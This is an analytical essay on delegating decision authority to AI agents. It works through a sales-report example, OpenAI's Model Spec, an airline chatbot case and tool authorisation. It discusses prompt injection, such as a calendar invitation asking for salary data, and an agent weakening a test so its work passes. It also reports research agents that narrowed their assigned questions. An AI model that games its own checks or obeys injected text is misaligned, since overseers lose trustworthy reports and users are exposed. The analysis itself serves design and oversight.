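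The study cannot show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have affected how often Claude asked. People's reasons for interrupting hint at questions Claude failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude might have avoided some of those interruptions by asking first, but others surely concerned things it had no reason to doubt.

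Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, even though they also more often let it run without approving each step. Anthropic reads this as a shift in supervision, from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. If that is right, an agent can ask less often when somebody is watching. The sales agent works at night, so the rate of questions that suits a programmer at a desk may be too low for it.

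Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product changed over the same months, so these figures do not show that intervening less improved the results.

To judge an agent's questions, a tester has to know which cases needed one. Suppose the company tests its agent on 100 failures, 20 of which call for a question, and the agent asks in 30 cases, including 15 of those 20. Half of its questions were needed (its precision is 50%), and it asked in three quarters of the cases that needed a question (its recall is 75%). An agent that asked every time would have perfect recall, so the test must include plenty of failures that the agent should repair without asking.

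Two recent benchmarks apply similar ideas to unrequested help, and Ferreira considers them the closest existing measurements of the timing side of the activation problem. ProAgentBench uses recordings of real work sessions and separates deciding when to help from deciding how. It uses precision as a proxy for the disruption caused by interruptions, since low precision means many unwanted offers. Its results show that access to long-term memory and earlier context improves predictions of when to help. ProactBench tests whether an agent acts on needs that the user has not stated. A high score is evidence of attentiveness, but the rule in OpenAI's document may require an agent to get approval before acting on an unstated need.

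Ferreira objects that these benchmarks mostly score timing as an isolated decision and do not check whether the agent was acting within a standing grant of authority. Ferreira also cites work on coding agents that found no benchmark yet tests monitoring, relevance, timing, framing and silence together. We therefore know more about whether agents spot chances to help than about whether they leave the right things alone.

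### Too many questions and too few

Each unnecessary question does little harm, but the harm adds up. The engineer loses concentration, work stops until an answer comes, and after enough trivial questions the engineer starts answering carelessly. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions partly for this last reason. When several agents share a job, they may all ask one person the same question, or each may leave it to another to ask.

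Guessing instead of asking usually does no harm, because the agent's guess is often right. But a wrong guess can cause many times more trouble than asking would have, and the error can spread. If the agent wrongly assumes that "gross_amount" already has refunds subtracted, it may repair the query, update the chart that depends on it and send the report, all based on that assumption. An engineer who sees only that the program ran successfully has no reason to look for the mistake.

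With the invented payoffs above, asking about the emails is better unless the agent is almost certain. When the agent is naming a temporary file, a wrong guess does less harm than interrupting someone with a question. The company would therefore do better to require questions before actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, and to let the agent make small, reversible choices and report them afterwards. A single target for how often an agent should ask would be a mistake because it ignores this difference.

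Better design can also make questions less of a burden on the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model replies with a single message that lists its assumptions about flights, hotel and budget for the user to correct. Ferreira cites experiments by Iqbal and Bailey in which holding notifications until a break between tasks could reduce frustration and speed up people's reactions. When the agent cannot tell exactly what the user wants, it can do a smaller part of the job. Horvitz had LookOut show a whole week of the calendar when it could not identify the day of a meeting. The sales agent could likewise repair the query, save the report as a draft, and leave one message for the morning that covers the missing day, the refunds and the 400 emails.

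## Decision authority and how it differs from ability and permission

Suppose the sales agent asks in its morning message whether to subtract refunds from the sales figure. A new colleague in the sales team says yes, and the head of finance says no. The colleague may know the subject better, but the engineer will build the report on the head of finance's answer, because in this company the head of finance decides what the figures mean. After that, anyone who disagrees has to get the decision changed.

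Decision authority is the right to make a decision that stands until someone entitled to reverse it does so. Being correct is neither necessary nor sufficient for having this right. If the head of finance makes the wrong decision, it still stands until it is reversed, and a colleague's better answer remains a suggestion.

### Ability, permission and power

In *On the Formal Representation of Rights Relations* (1986), the logician David Makinson gives the example of a church that forbids its priests to marry a member to a non-member unless the couple promise to raise their children in the faith. Suppose a priest performs the ceremony without this promise. The church may punish the priest, but under its own rules the couple are married. The priest had the power to marry them without having permission to do so.

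Jones and Sergot (1996), in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*, built a logic for such cases around the relation "counts as". In simplified form, they express a power like this:

Eₓ A ⇒ₛ F

When x brings about A, this counts in institution s as establishing F. In Makinson's example, x is the priest, A is the ceremony, s is the church and F is the marriage. The formula does not specify whether the rules allow x to bring about A or whether x is able to, so each needs a separate statement. Power is also relative to an institution, so a marriage that counts in the church may not count in civil law, and an approval that counts inside a company may not count for its customers.

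Permission here means what the rules allow. Tool permission, which is what the software allows, counts as part of ability, because an agent whose account lacks write access cannot make a change even if everyone would welcome it.

Ability, permission and power can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. In these invented cases, someone approves a repair to the sales report, comments on it, or would approve or comment on it if able.

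| Able? | Permitted? | Would it count as approval? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent approves its own one-line repair under a rule that lets it |
| Yes | No | Yes | The duty engineer approves a repair during a freeze on changes; the approval stands and the engineer gets a reprimand |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent comments "looks fine" on a repair; anyone may comment, but a comment approves nothing |
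| Yes | No | No | The agent finds the engineer's password and records an approval with it; the company treats the approval as void |
| No | Yes | Yes | The duty engineer wants to approve a repair but is on a train with no connection |
| No | No | Yes | The duty engineer is on the same train during a freeze |
| No | Yes | No | The agent may comment on a repair, but the comment function is down |
| No | No | No | A supplier's agent has no account and no role in the company |

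The engineer's approval during the freeze is forbidden but valid, like the marriage. A company can choose whether such approvals stand. If they do, colleagues can rely on a recorded approval without checking whether it broke a rule, and the company can reprimand the engineer afterwards. This works partly because engineers want to avoid reprimands. Agents lack that restraint, as Shajari points out, so it is usually safer to make an agent's forbidden approvals void, even though people then have more to check before relying on one.

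The approval made with the stolen password looks genuine in the records, so the company can't conclude that an approval is valid just because its software accepted it.

### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to decide may not be the one who makes the choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows what the options are worth.

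In a simple version of their model, a principal and an agent can choose one of several projects or do nothing. They may prefer different projects, and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. A principal who learns this picks the project that is best for the principal. Otherwise, the principal accepts the agent's proposal, if there is one, because on average it is better than doing nothing. If neither learns what the projects are worth, they do nothing.

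Principal chooses = E

Agent chooses in effect = (1 − E) · e

Nobody chooses = (1 − E) · (1 − e)

Suppose the principal learns enough to choose in 20% of cases and the agent, independently, in 90%. The principal then chooses in 20% of cases, the agent in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and nobody in the remaining 8%. The agent has no formal right to decide any case, so the approvals alone would show the principal's name on every decision.

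The formal right is still worth something to the principal. Let B be the value of the best project to the principal, and α the average share of that value that the agent's preferred project brings. Leaving aside the cost of learning, the principal can expect:

If the principal keeps the right = E · B + (1 − E) · e · α · B

If the agent gets the right = e · α · B + (1 − e) · E · B

With B = 100 and α = 0.6, keeping the right to decide is worth 63.2 to the principal, and giving it away is worth 56. The difference comes from the 18% of cases in which the principal and the agent both know the options and a principal who kept the right can insist on the better project. A principal who never learns anything gets 54 either way. So if reviewers approve everything without understanding it, the choices are the same as if the agent had the formal right, although a person has approved them.

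The 72% figure assumes that the principal and the agent each learn either everything relevant or nothing, and that an agent that has learned nothing makes no proposal. It also assumes that their interests are close enough that accepting an unchecked proposal is better than doing nothing. The figure further assumes that the two learn independently, but this matters little here, because the agent decides between 70% and 80% of cases however their knowledge overlaps.

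That final assumption fits AI agents badly, because a language model can write a confident proposal whether or not it has found the answer. If the agent always proposes something and the reviewer cannot recognise a guess, the agent decides 80% of cases and is guessing in one in ten of those. Approving unchecked work may also no longer make sense. If a wrong repair does 40 times as much harm as a right one does good, Horvitz's threshold implies that a reviewer who can't check repairs should approve them only if about 98% are right.

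Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to hand over the formal right to decide. An employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate the options, so closer supervision can leave the employee knowing less. This probably doesn't apply well to software agents, since one that starts each task with the same model and instructions won't work less thoroughly because an engineer overruled it last week. Saving the reviewer's time is still a good reason to delegate, and a reviewer who has to cover more agents will understand less of what each one proposes.

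The company can estimate how often its reviewer really decides. It could put 50 faulty repairs into an isolated copy of the review queue, where none can reach customers, and count how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops ten, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. Giving the reviewer smaller repairs or independently calculated totals might raise this rate, but adding a second approval button probably wouldn't.

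### The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec

An agent also needs a way to tell whose instructions to follow when they conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec does this with a chain of command, which gives each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI published the latest edition on 29 October 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI set out the levels in the October 2025 edition as follows:

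| Level | Source of the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | Root rules, or OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | The builder of the application, and some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
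| User | The person using the application, and some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; users can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any higher level, even through hints in the context |
| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own messages, quoted text and attachments | Not applicable, because the model should treat them as information |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because OpenAI would then have to rule on moral questions very broadly. The company prefers a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that people can change.

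A rule's level therefore determines who can change it. Controlling and communicating side effects used to be a root rule. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition makes it a user-level principle. Users can now explicitly override it, although thezvi cites an AI model's opinion that the move changes little in practice.

When two instructions come from the same level of authority, the later one replaces the earlier one. thezvi discusses an example in which a user tells the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, then place the order if the user confirms it. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. A company can bind its staff more firmly by putting a rule in the developer's instructions, where a tired engineer using the agent at 3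 a.m. cannot override it.

Tool outputs have no authority by default because almost anyone may have written them. A web page or an email can contain text that looks like a command, and obeying it would let a stranger direct the agent. Planting such text to attack an agent is called prompt injection. The model's own messages also have no authority, because otherwise a model could acquire a right just by writing that it had one. Developers can also insert messages in the model's name that it never produced.

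Someone with authority can delegate some of it to a document. An engineer might tell the agent to follow the company's repair manual. The manual's instructions then carry the engineer's authority for that repair. The delegation can also be partial, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where a developer tells a shop's assistant to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but to ignore anything that affects substance. The preferences include a specific greeting and any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should use the greeting and refuse the discount.

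Delegation can also be implicit, as OpenAI clarified in October 2025 (*Model Release Notes*). Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, which explains how to work on the code. The model should ignore instructions in such files that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases it should make its best guess and clearly say so. Even explicit delegation has limits. If a user tells the model to follow a company wiki page and the page contains an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication, the model should stop and ask, because an attacker may have altered the page.

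A grant of authority may also cover less than its wording suggests. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an agent that may pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking, but must still stop in some cases involving the supplier's bank details. Permission to pay a known supplier does not settle where the money should go. A model also cannot fill the gaps by predicting the user's answer. Under the 2026 edition, it may help users reflect on a choice, but it may not treat its prediction as their decision.

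The chain of command ranks instructions by the channel they arrive through, and a company may rank its people differently. A message from the new sales colleague has user-level authority over the model if it arrives through the user's channel. The model may then correctly follow the colleague's instruction to subtract refunds, even though the colleague has no power to decide that question for the company. The company has to tell the agent who can decide what, for example in the developer's instructions, and give it a way to check who is writing.

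Although the levels are evidence of which instruction should prevail, they are only weak evidence of which one a model will follow, because OpenAI's training can lag behind new editions of the Spec and cannot cover every situation.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company may have to pay for what its software tells people even if the software had no authority to decide anything. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused his claim.

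In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the misleading answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

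The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had changed the refund policy or had the power to grant a refund. If an employee with that power had granted Moffatt a refund against instructions, the grant would have been valid though forbidden, and he could have based his claim on it without showing that anyone had been careless. His actual claim depended on carelessness and on his having relied on the chatbot's answer. A customer who saw the same answer only after buying a ticket and flying would probably fail with such a claim, because the answer would not have caused the loss.

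A company can be liable for information its chatbot gives even if the chatbot has no authority, so the fact that Air Canada had to pay doesn't show that its chatbot had authority. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

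The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada's defence was weak. For example, the airline referred to its contract terms but did not supply the relevant part. The law can also bind a company through apparent authority, when the company's own conduct leads outsiders to believe that someone may act for it. The tribunal did not rely on that doctrine, so the case is poor evidence of how a court would treat a chatbot that appeared to make a binding offer.

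### The objection that software only executes

Someone might object that software cannot have decision authority, because a program only executes what people have already decided. Courts have sometimes reasoned similarly. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to determine whether a trading firm knew that the prices in certain automated trades were a mistake. Because the firm's program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the court examined what the programmer had known.

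The objection works well for fixed rules. A developer who wrote code months ago to hold back any report with an empty day in effect decided then to hold back tonight's report. The objection works less well for an agent that has to determine whether sales should include refunds. Perhaps nobody at the company had considered that question before the agent ran, and the company had decided only that the agent's answer would stand. The company can check this by asking whether the engineer would have built the report just as readily on the opposite answer. If so, the agent's output settled the question.

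An output can settle a question without any understanding behind it, as when a coin toss decides which football team kicks off. The objection is still correct about rights. A coin has none, and legal systems generally do not treat software as something that can hold rights or owe duties. A company that "gives an agent authority" has adopted a rule that certain outputs will settle certain questions. People can withdraw the rule, and they remain answerable for its results.

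The company can therefore be said to have decided, in the sense that it must answer for the decision, even though nobody there picked the answer. A company that fully accepted the objection would have no reason to list the questions its agents settle, because it would believe there were none. It would be especially likely to miss choices of method, which an agent can make in a line of code that nobody reads as a decision.

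## Authority over the method and over the product

Suppose the engineer reads the sales agent's morning message and replies, "Go ahead and fix it." The agent now has permission to do the work, but the engineer hasn't said how it may produce the figures or what they should show. The reply doesn't give the agent methodology authority to estimate the missing day or product authority to decide about refunds, and the engineer may not have product authority to give.

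### Closed and open delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone, whose theory of delegation also covers help that goes beyond a request, distinguish closed from open delegation. In closed delegation, the principal gives the agent a complete plan to carry out. In open delegation, the principal gives only a goal, and the agent works out the plan. Most requests fall somewhere in between:

| What the principal specifies | What the agent may choose | Example |
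|---|---|---|
| Every step | Only details too small to mention | "Change 'amount' to 'gross_amount' in line 40" |
| The approach | The steps | "Make the query use the new column name" |
| The goal and the checks that the result must pass | The approach | "Get the report running, and leave the tests as they are" |
| Only the goal | The approach and the checks | "Get the report running with reliable totals" |

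The difference matters most when the plan fails. If line 40 contains something else, an agent given the first instruction should report back, while one given the third may look for another way. Even closed delegation leaves some room for choice, because principals never spell out steps that seem too simple to explain. Changing a column name seems that simple, but the new column may hold different figures.

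None of these instructions lets the agent change the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar progression in its employees' careers. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, such as repairing an export button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Designing the approach takes methodology authority, and choosing what to build takes product authority. Anthropic says that in engineering, its people give Claude the goal but no longer need to give it the method. This describes Claude's competence, and whoever assigns a task can still insist on a particular method.

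### Three decisions in one line of code

Suppose the sales table has one row per day, and the old query simply added up the amounts:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM daily_sales`

The agent replaces it with this:

`SELECT SUM(COALESCE(gross_amount, estimate) - refunds) FROM daily_sales`

`COALESCE` takes the first value that isn't empty, and `estimate` holds the average of the days on either side. Suppose also that the company had $10,000 in sales on each of the six recorded days, and that another system recorded $500 in refunds on each of the seven days.

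| Change | Kind of decision | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|
| Use the new column name | Execution | $60,000 |
| Also estimate the missing day | Method | $70,000 |
| Also subtract refunds | Product | $66,500 |

The change is one line long, and a reviewer expecting a renamed column might approve it in seconds. The program runs again and the total looks plausible. But the company has now told 400 customers that "sales" means sales after refunds, and that it has a figure for a day when it recorded nothing.

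Even the smallest edit can involve a product decision. If the old "amount" column was net of refunds and the new one isn't, changing only the name would also redefine sales. The agent can check by comparing past reports with the table's current values for the same days. If they match, probably only the name has changed. If they don't, the agent should ask the head of finance how to proceed.

### Tests, metrics and outliers

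An agent that may edit every file can also edit the tests that check its work. Suppose two of the report's tests fail. One looks for a column called "amount", and updating the name doesn't change what the test checks. The other requires a figure for every day. The agent could make that test pass by editing it to skip empty days, but this would change what the company accepts as a finished report.

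The second edit requires methodology authority because other people rely on the test. An engineer who sees "all tests passed" assumes that the report met the original standard. If the agent has lowered the standard, the message is still literally true, but the engineer will draw the wrong conclusion. The old test may well have been too strict, in which case the agent can say so and propose a new one.

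Changing a metric can have the same effect. If a shop receives nine orders of $100 and one of $5,000, the mean order is $590 and the median is $100. Both are correct, but a reader would draw very different conclusions about a typical customer from each. Dropping the large order as an outlier also brings the mean down to $100. Whether that order was a typing error for $50 is a question of fact, and if it was, someone should correct it. If the order was genuine, leaving it out is a choice about what counts as evidence. An agent that makes this choice after seeing both averages can pick the one that suits its conclusion, so it is safer to set a rule for outliers before calculating the result.

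A principal can give an agent wide freedom in its approach without letting it change the checks on its work. For example, in a test Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Those figures would mean little if the models had been free to loosen the checks. METR's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol similarly depended on which methods METR allowed.

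### What AI companies report about their own research

Developers now use agents in almost every stage of AI research, which makes it a good source of evidence on who decides what. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. On this account, people have kept product authority and a good part of methodology authority.

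OpenAI's supporting data are less clear. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but agents may still make important choices often, since a decision can take very few words. The decision to subtract refunds, for example, took one word and a minus sign. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People were clearly steering the agents, but the figure doesn't separate corrections to the code from changes of method or goal. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

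Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company published later that month, is also self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* means it can complete most of a task end to end from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

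The definition of "leads" concerns how much of the work Claude does, although the word suggests authority. A high-level prompt probably leaves much of the method open, so the rise is some evidence that Claude now makes more choices of method, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gave Claude the right to settle them. The index could rise without new authority if a better model finished more tasks from the same prompts. Authority over the goal would become an issue mainly at AL5, where a system would identify the problem and determine what work was needed. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry lacks a standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

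METR, an outside evaluator, reached a broadly similar conclusion after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In its report of 5 November, it found that human researchers still control the process and that much of the acceleration comes from using AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's estimate of a doubled pace concerns models' ability to do "well specified tasks", where someone has already settled much of what the result should be. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, so outsiders can't fully check it.

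The division of labour looks similar among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. "Planning" covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, so the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made could be mostly choices of method or could include many decisions about the product. The study used a classifier to identify who made each decision in the transcript, which measures something closer to real authority than to the formal right to decide.

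How much an organisation uses AI is a poor guide to how much authority it gives AI. A company could let agents write nearly all its code and still have people make every decision about the system's architecture (how its main parts fit together). For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields from banking to defence. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI generates 22% of the production code. At a software-services firm, an engineer described AI as "a genius junior engineer" that needs constant validation. In one government ministry, 94% of staff use generative AI every day, while the policies for it are still unfinished. Bosch and colleagues therefore reject a single scale of AI adoption and treat the scope of an agent's authority as one of eight dimensions. They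 chose the interviewees for variety, so the study shows the range of arrangements but not how common each one is.

### Two research questions without a fixed test

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to choose their own methods. It took its research questions from two papers that had been submitted to a major AI conference but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for shifts in the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

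The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to the methods. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and one reviewer thought the results came from choices made after the fact.

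In the detector study, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. A sound proof that something is impossible can be a good answer to a request to build it, but the agent had shown only that its six attempts failed, so its paper addressed a much smaller question than the one it had received. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their study design may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no option to abstain.

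They had also tried to keep some control over the method. To prevent hasty conclusions, they barred the agents from writing for the first 48 hours unless a sub-agent rated the exploration as sufficient. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Letting another agent waive such a rule gives up part of the authority the rule is meant to protect.

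Dishonesty doesn't seem to have caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims when experiments failed to support them. A second run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, had many of the same problems, although that agent found data with a real shift. Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions, and the core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. But AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, so simple bias is a less likely explanation for the rejections.

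Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that went much better. Agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to judge for themselves when the evidence was good enough. That may explain much of the difference in results, although the research questions differed too. This is a reason to let agents choose their methods before letting them choose how the results are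 judged.

### When a choice of method changes the product

Method and product often overlap. Choosing between a mean and a median is a decision about method, but it also determines what "average order" means to the reader. Estimating the missing day changes a total that customers will see. Someone could fairly conclude that every choice of method is a small product decision, and that dividing authority between the two is artificial.

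A useful test is whether the principal, on learning of the choice, would think the agent had answered a different question. If so, the choice requires authority over the product. Otherwise it is a choice of method, even if the agent answered the question badly.

The test gives different results for the same operation, depending on its use. In a chart of the monthly trend, estimating one day out of 30 doesn't change the question. In a report that customers use to check invoices, even one estimated day might change it, because customers want to know what the company recorded. And if 20 of the 30 days were missing, the chart would be mostly guesswork, and the head of finance might reasonably call it a forecast. The objection is right that nobody can sort operations such as interpolation into method or product once and for all, but the company doesn't need to if it can apply the test to each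 use.

The principal's answer may also be unreliable. A manager who dislikes a low total may for that reason decide that the agent measured the wrong thing, so it is better for the agent to describe the choice before showing the figure. Several small choices can each seem harmless but together change the product, so the agent should describe them together. If the principal has never thought about the matter and can't answer, it is safer to treat the choice as a product decision until someone entitled to make it does so. An agent can use the test to decide which choices to raise, but its prediction of the principal's answer doesn't settle them.

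The agent in the example could split its one-line change into three and submit each separately. The engineer could then approve the new column name immediately, whoever sets the rules for the figures could decide on the estimate, and the refunds could wait for the head of finance.

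## Tool permission and what it can enforce

Once the engineer approves the new column name, the sales agent has the authority to rename the column. It also needs tool permission, which means the harness and the systems behind it must allow the edit. They may also allow actions that nobody has approved.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose the agent has made the edit and now tries to rerun the report. The model writes a request to call the function `run_job` with `nightly_report` as its argument. The harness first checks that the function exists and that the argument has the right form. If either check fails, it returns an error to the model.

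The harness then has to identify the caller to the company's job scheduler, the program that starts the nightly jobs. It does this with a credential, such as a password, a key or a short-lived token. Checking the credential is called authentication, and it shows only that the request comes from the agent's account.

A policy check handles authorisation by comparing the request with stored rules to decide whether that account may run this job. If the call passes, and a person approves it where the rules require that, the scheduler runs the job and the harness records what happened. The order varies between products, and both the harness and the scheduler may run checks of their own.

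*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should authorise each tool call as it happens, because a broad approval at the start of a task covers actions the model hasn't chosen yet. It also argues that a control outside the model should do the authorising.

### The information a check needs

Surapani and colleagues describe a call with seven pieces of information, which they call the invocation tuple:

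Invocation = (principals, operation, target, arguments, scope, context, provenance)

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent hands the booking to a sub-agent, which tries to charge the user's card. The last column of the table shows the same fields for the sales report.

| Field | Question | Paying for the flight | Rerunning the sales report |
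|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Who acts, and for whom? | The booking sub-agent, for the main agent, the company that runs it and the user | The sales agent, for the engineer and the company |
| Operation | What would the call do? | Charge a credit card | Run a job |
| Target | On which system or object? | The payment service | The job scheduler |
| Arguments | With what details? | $847, the user's stored card, the airline | `nightly_report`, yesterday's date |
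| Scope | For which task, within what limits? | A flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, for at most $1,500 | Repair the query; no rerun until a person has looked at the totals |
| Context | When, and until when? | Three minutes into the session, with no earlier payment | 9 a.m., totals not yet checked; the engineer's go-ahead ends at noon |
| Provenance | What led to the call? | The user's request, the handover, and search results with $847 as the lowest fare | The alert, the engineer's reply and a test run |

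The scheduler probably checks only the agent's account, the operation, the target and the arguments, and the rerun is acceptable on those grounds. But the scope and context show that it breaks the company's rule, because nobody has looked at the totals yet. Common credentials also leave out scope and context. For example, OAuth, a standard way to give one program limited access to another, can grant a right such as `email.send`, but that label doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

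An expiry time on the credential doesn't fully settle when permission should end. If the user cancels the trip while the sub-agent is still comparing fares, its right to pay should end immediately, even if its token is valid for another hour. Surapani and colleagues found no standard mechanism for this in the 89 sources they reviewed.

The paper offers the tuple as a shared vocabulary and doesn't test a system built on it. The scope is probably the hardest field to fill, because an instruction like "Go ahead and fix it" doesn't list the permitted operations. If the model writes that list itself, the check depends on the judgement it was supposed to limit.

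### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, is that each user and program should have only the permissions its job needs. Developers can often work these out for ordinary software because they write its steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the permissions it needs change during the task, as Bucci, Caballero and colleagues point out in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation.

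Surapani and colleagues would apply the principle to the arguments an agent may use, the data a tool returns, and the permissions that sub-agents inherit, as well as to the list of tools. For the column repair, the sales agent needs to read the table, edit one query and run it in an isolated copy, but it doesn't need to write to the table. Without write permission, it couldn't fill in the empty day, however it understood the engineer's reply. But a later repair may require a correction in the table, and the agent will then have to wait for someone to grant the permission.

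### The confused deputy

Even an agent with few permissions can use them for the wrong person. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), where the deputy is a program that uses its own rights for someone who isn't entitled to them. In Bucci and colleagues' retelling of his case, Bob runs a compiler, a program that translates source code, under his own account. Alice may use it and choose the input and output files. As the output file, she names Bob's log, which she may read but not change. The compiler has Bob's permission to write there, so it overwrites the log and destroys its billing records.

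The sales agent could become a confused deputy without any attack. The new colleague in the sales team has no right to rerun reports but can send the agent a message. If the colleague asks for a rerun and the agent complies, the scheduler receives a valid request from the agent's account and runs the job.

Bucci and colleagues say the problem arises because naming a resource is separate from having permission to use it. If every request had to carry the requester's own permission for each file it names, Alice's call would fail because she doesn't have permission to write to the log.

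Text that an agent reads can also misdirect it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The task only allows the assistant to read the calendar. A check that enforces this limit will block the transfer even if the model mistakes the sentence for an instruction. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a failure of authorisation. The possible damage depends on what the agent can do at that moment, however cleverly the attack is worded.

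### Permission and reach

The computer scientist Mark Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access to a resource, from authority, which also covers what a program can cause through other programs. Authority in this sense doesn't mean the right to decide. For example, a program with no permission to write to a log may still be able to destroy the log's contents through another program that has it.

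The sales agent's permission is a single entry that lets it run `nightly_report`. That program has its own account on the mail server and a list of customers, so running it lets the agent send email to 400 inboxes.

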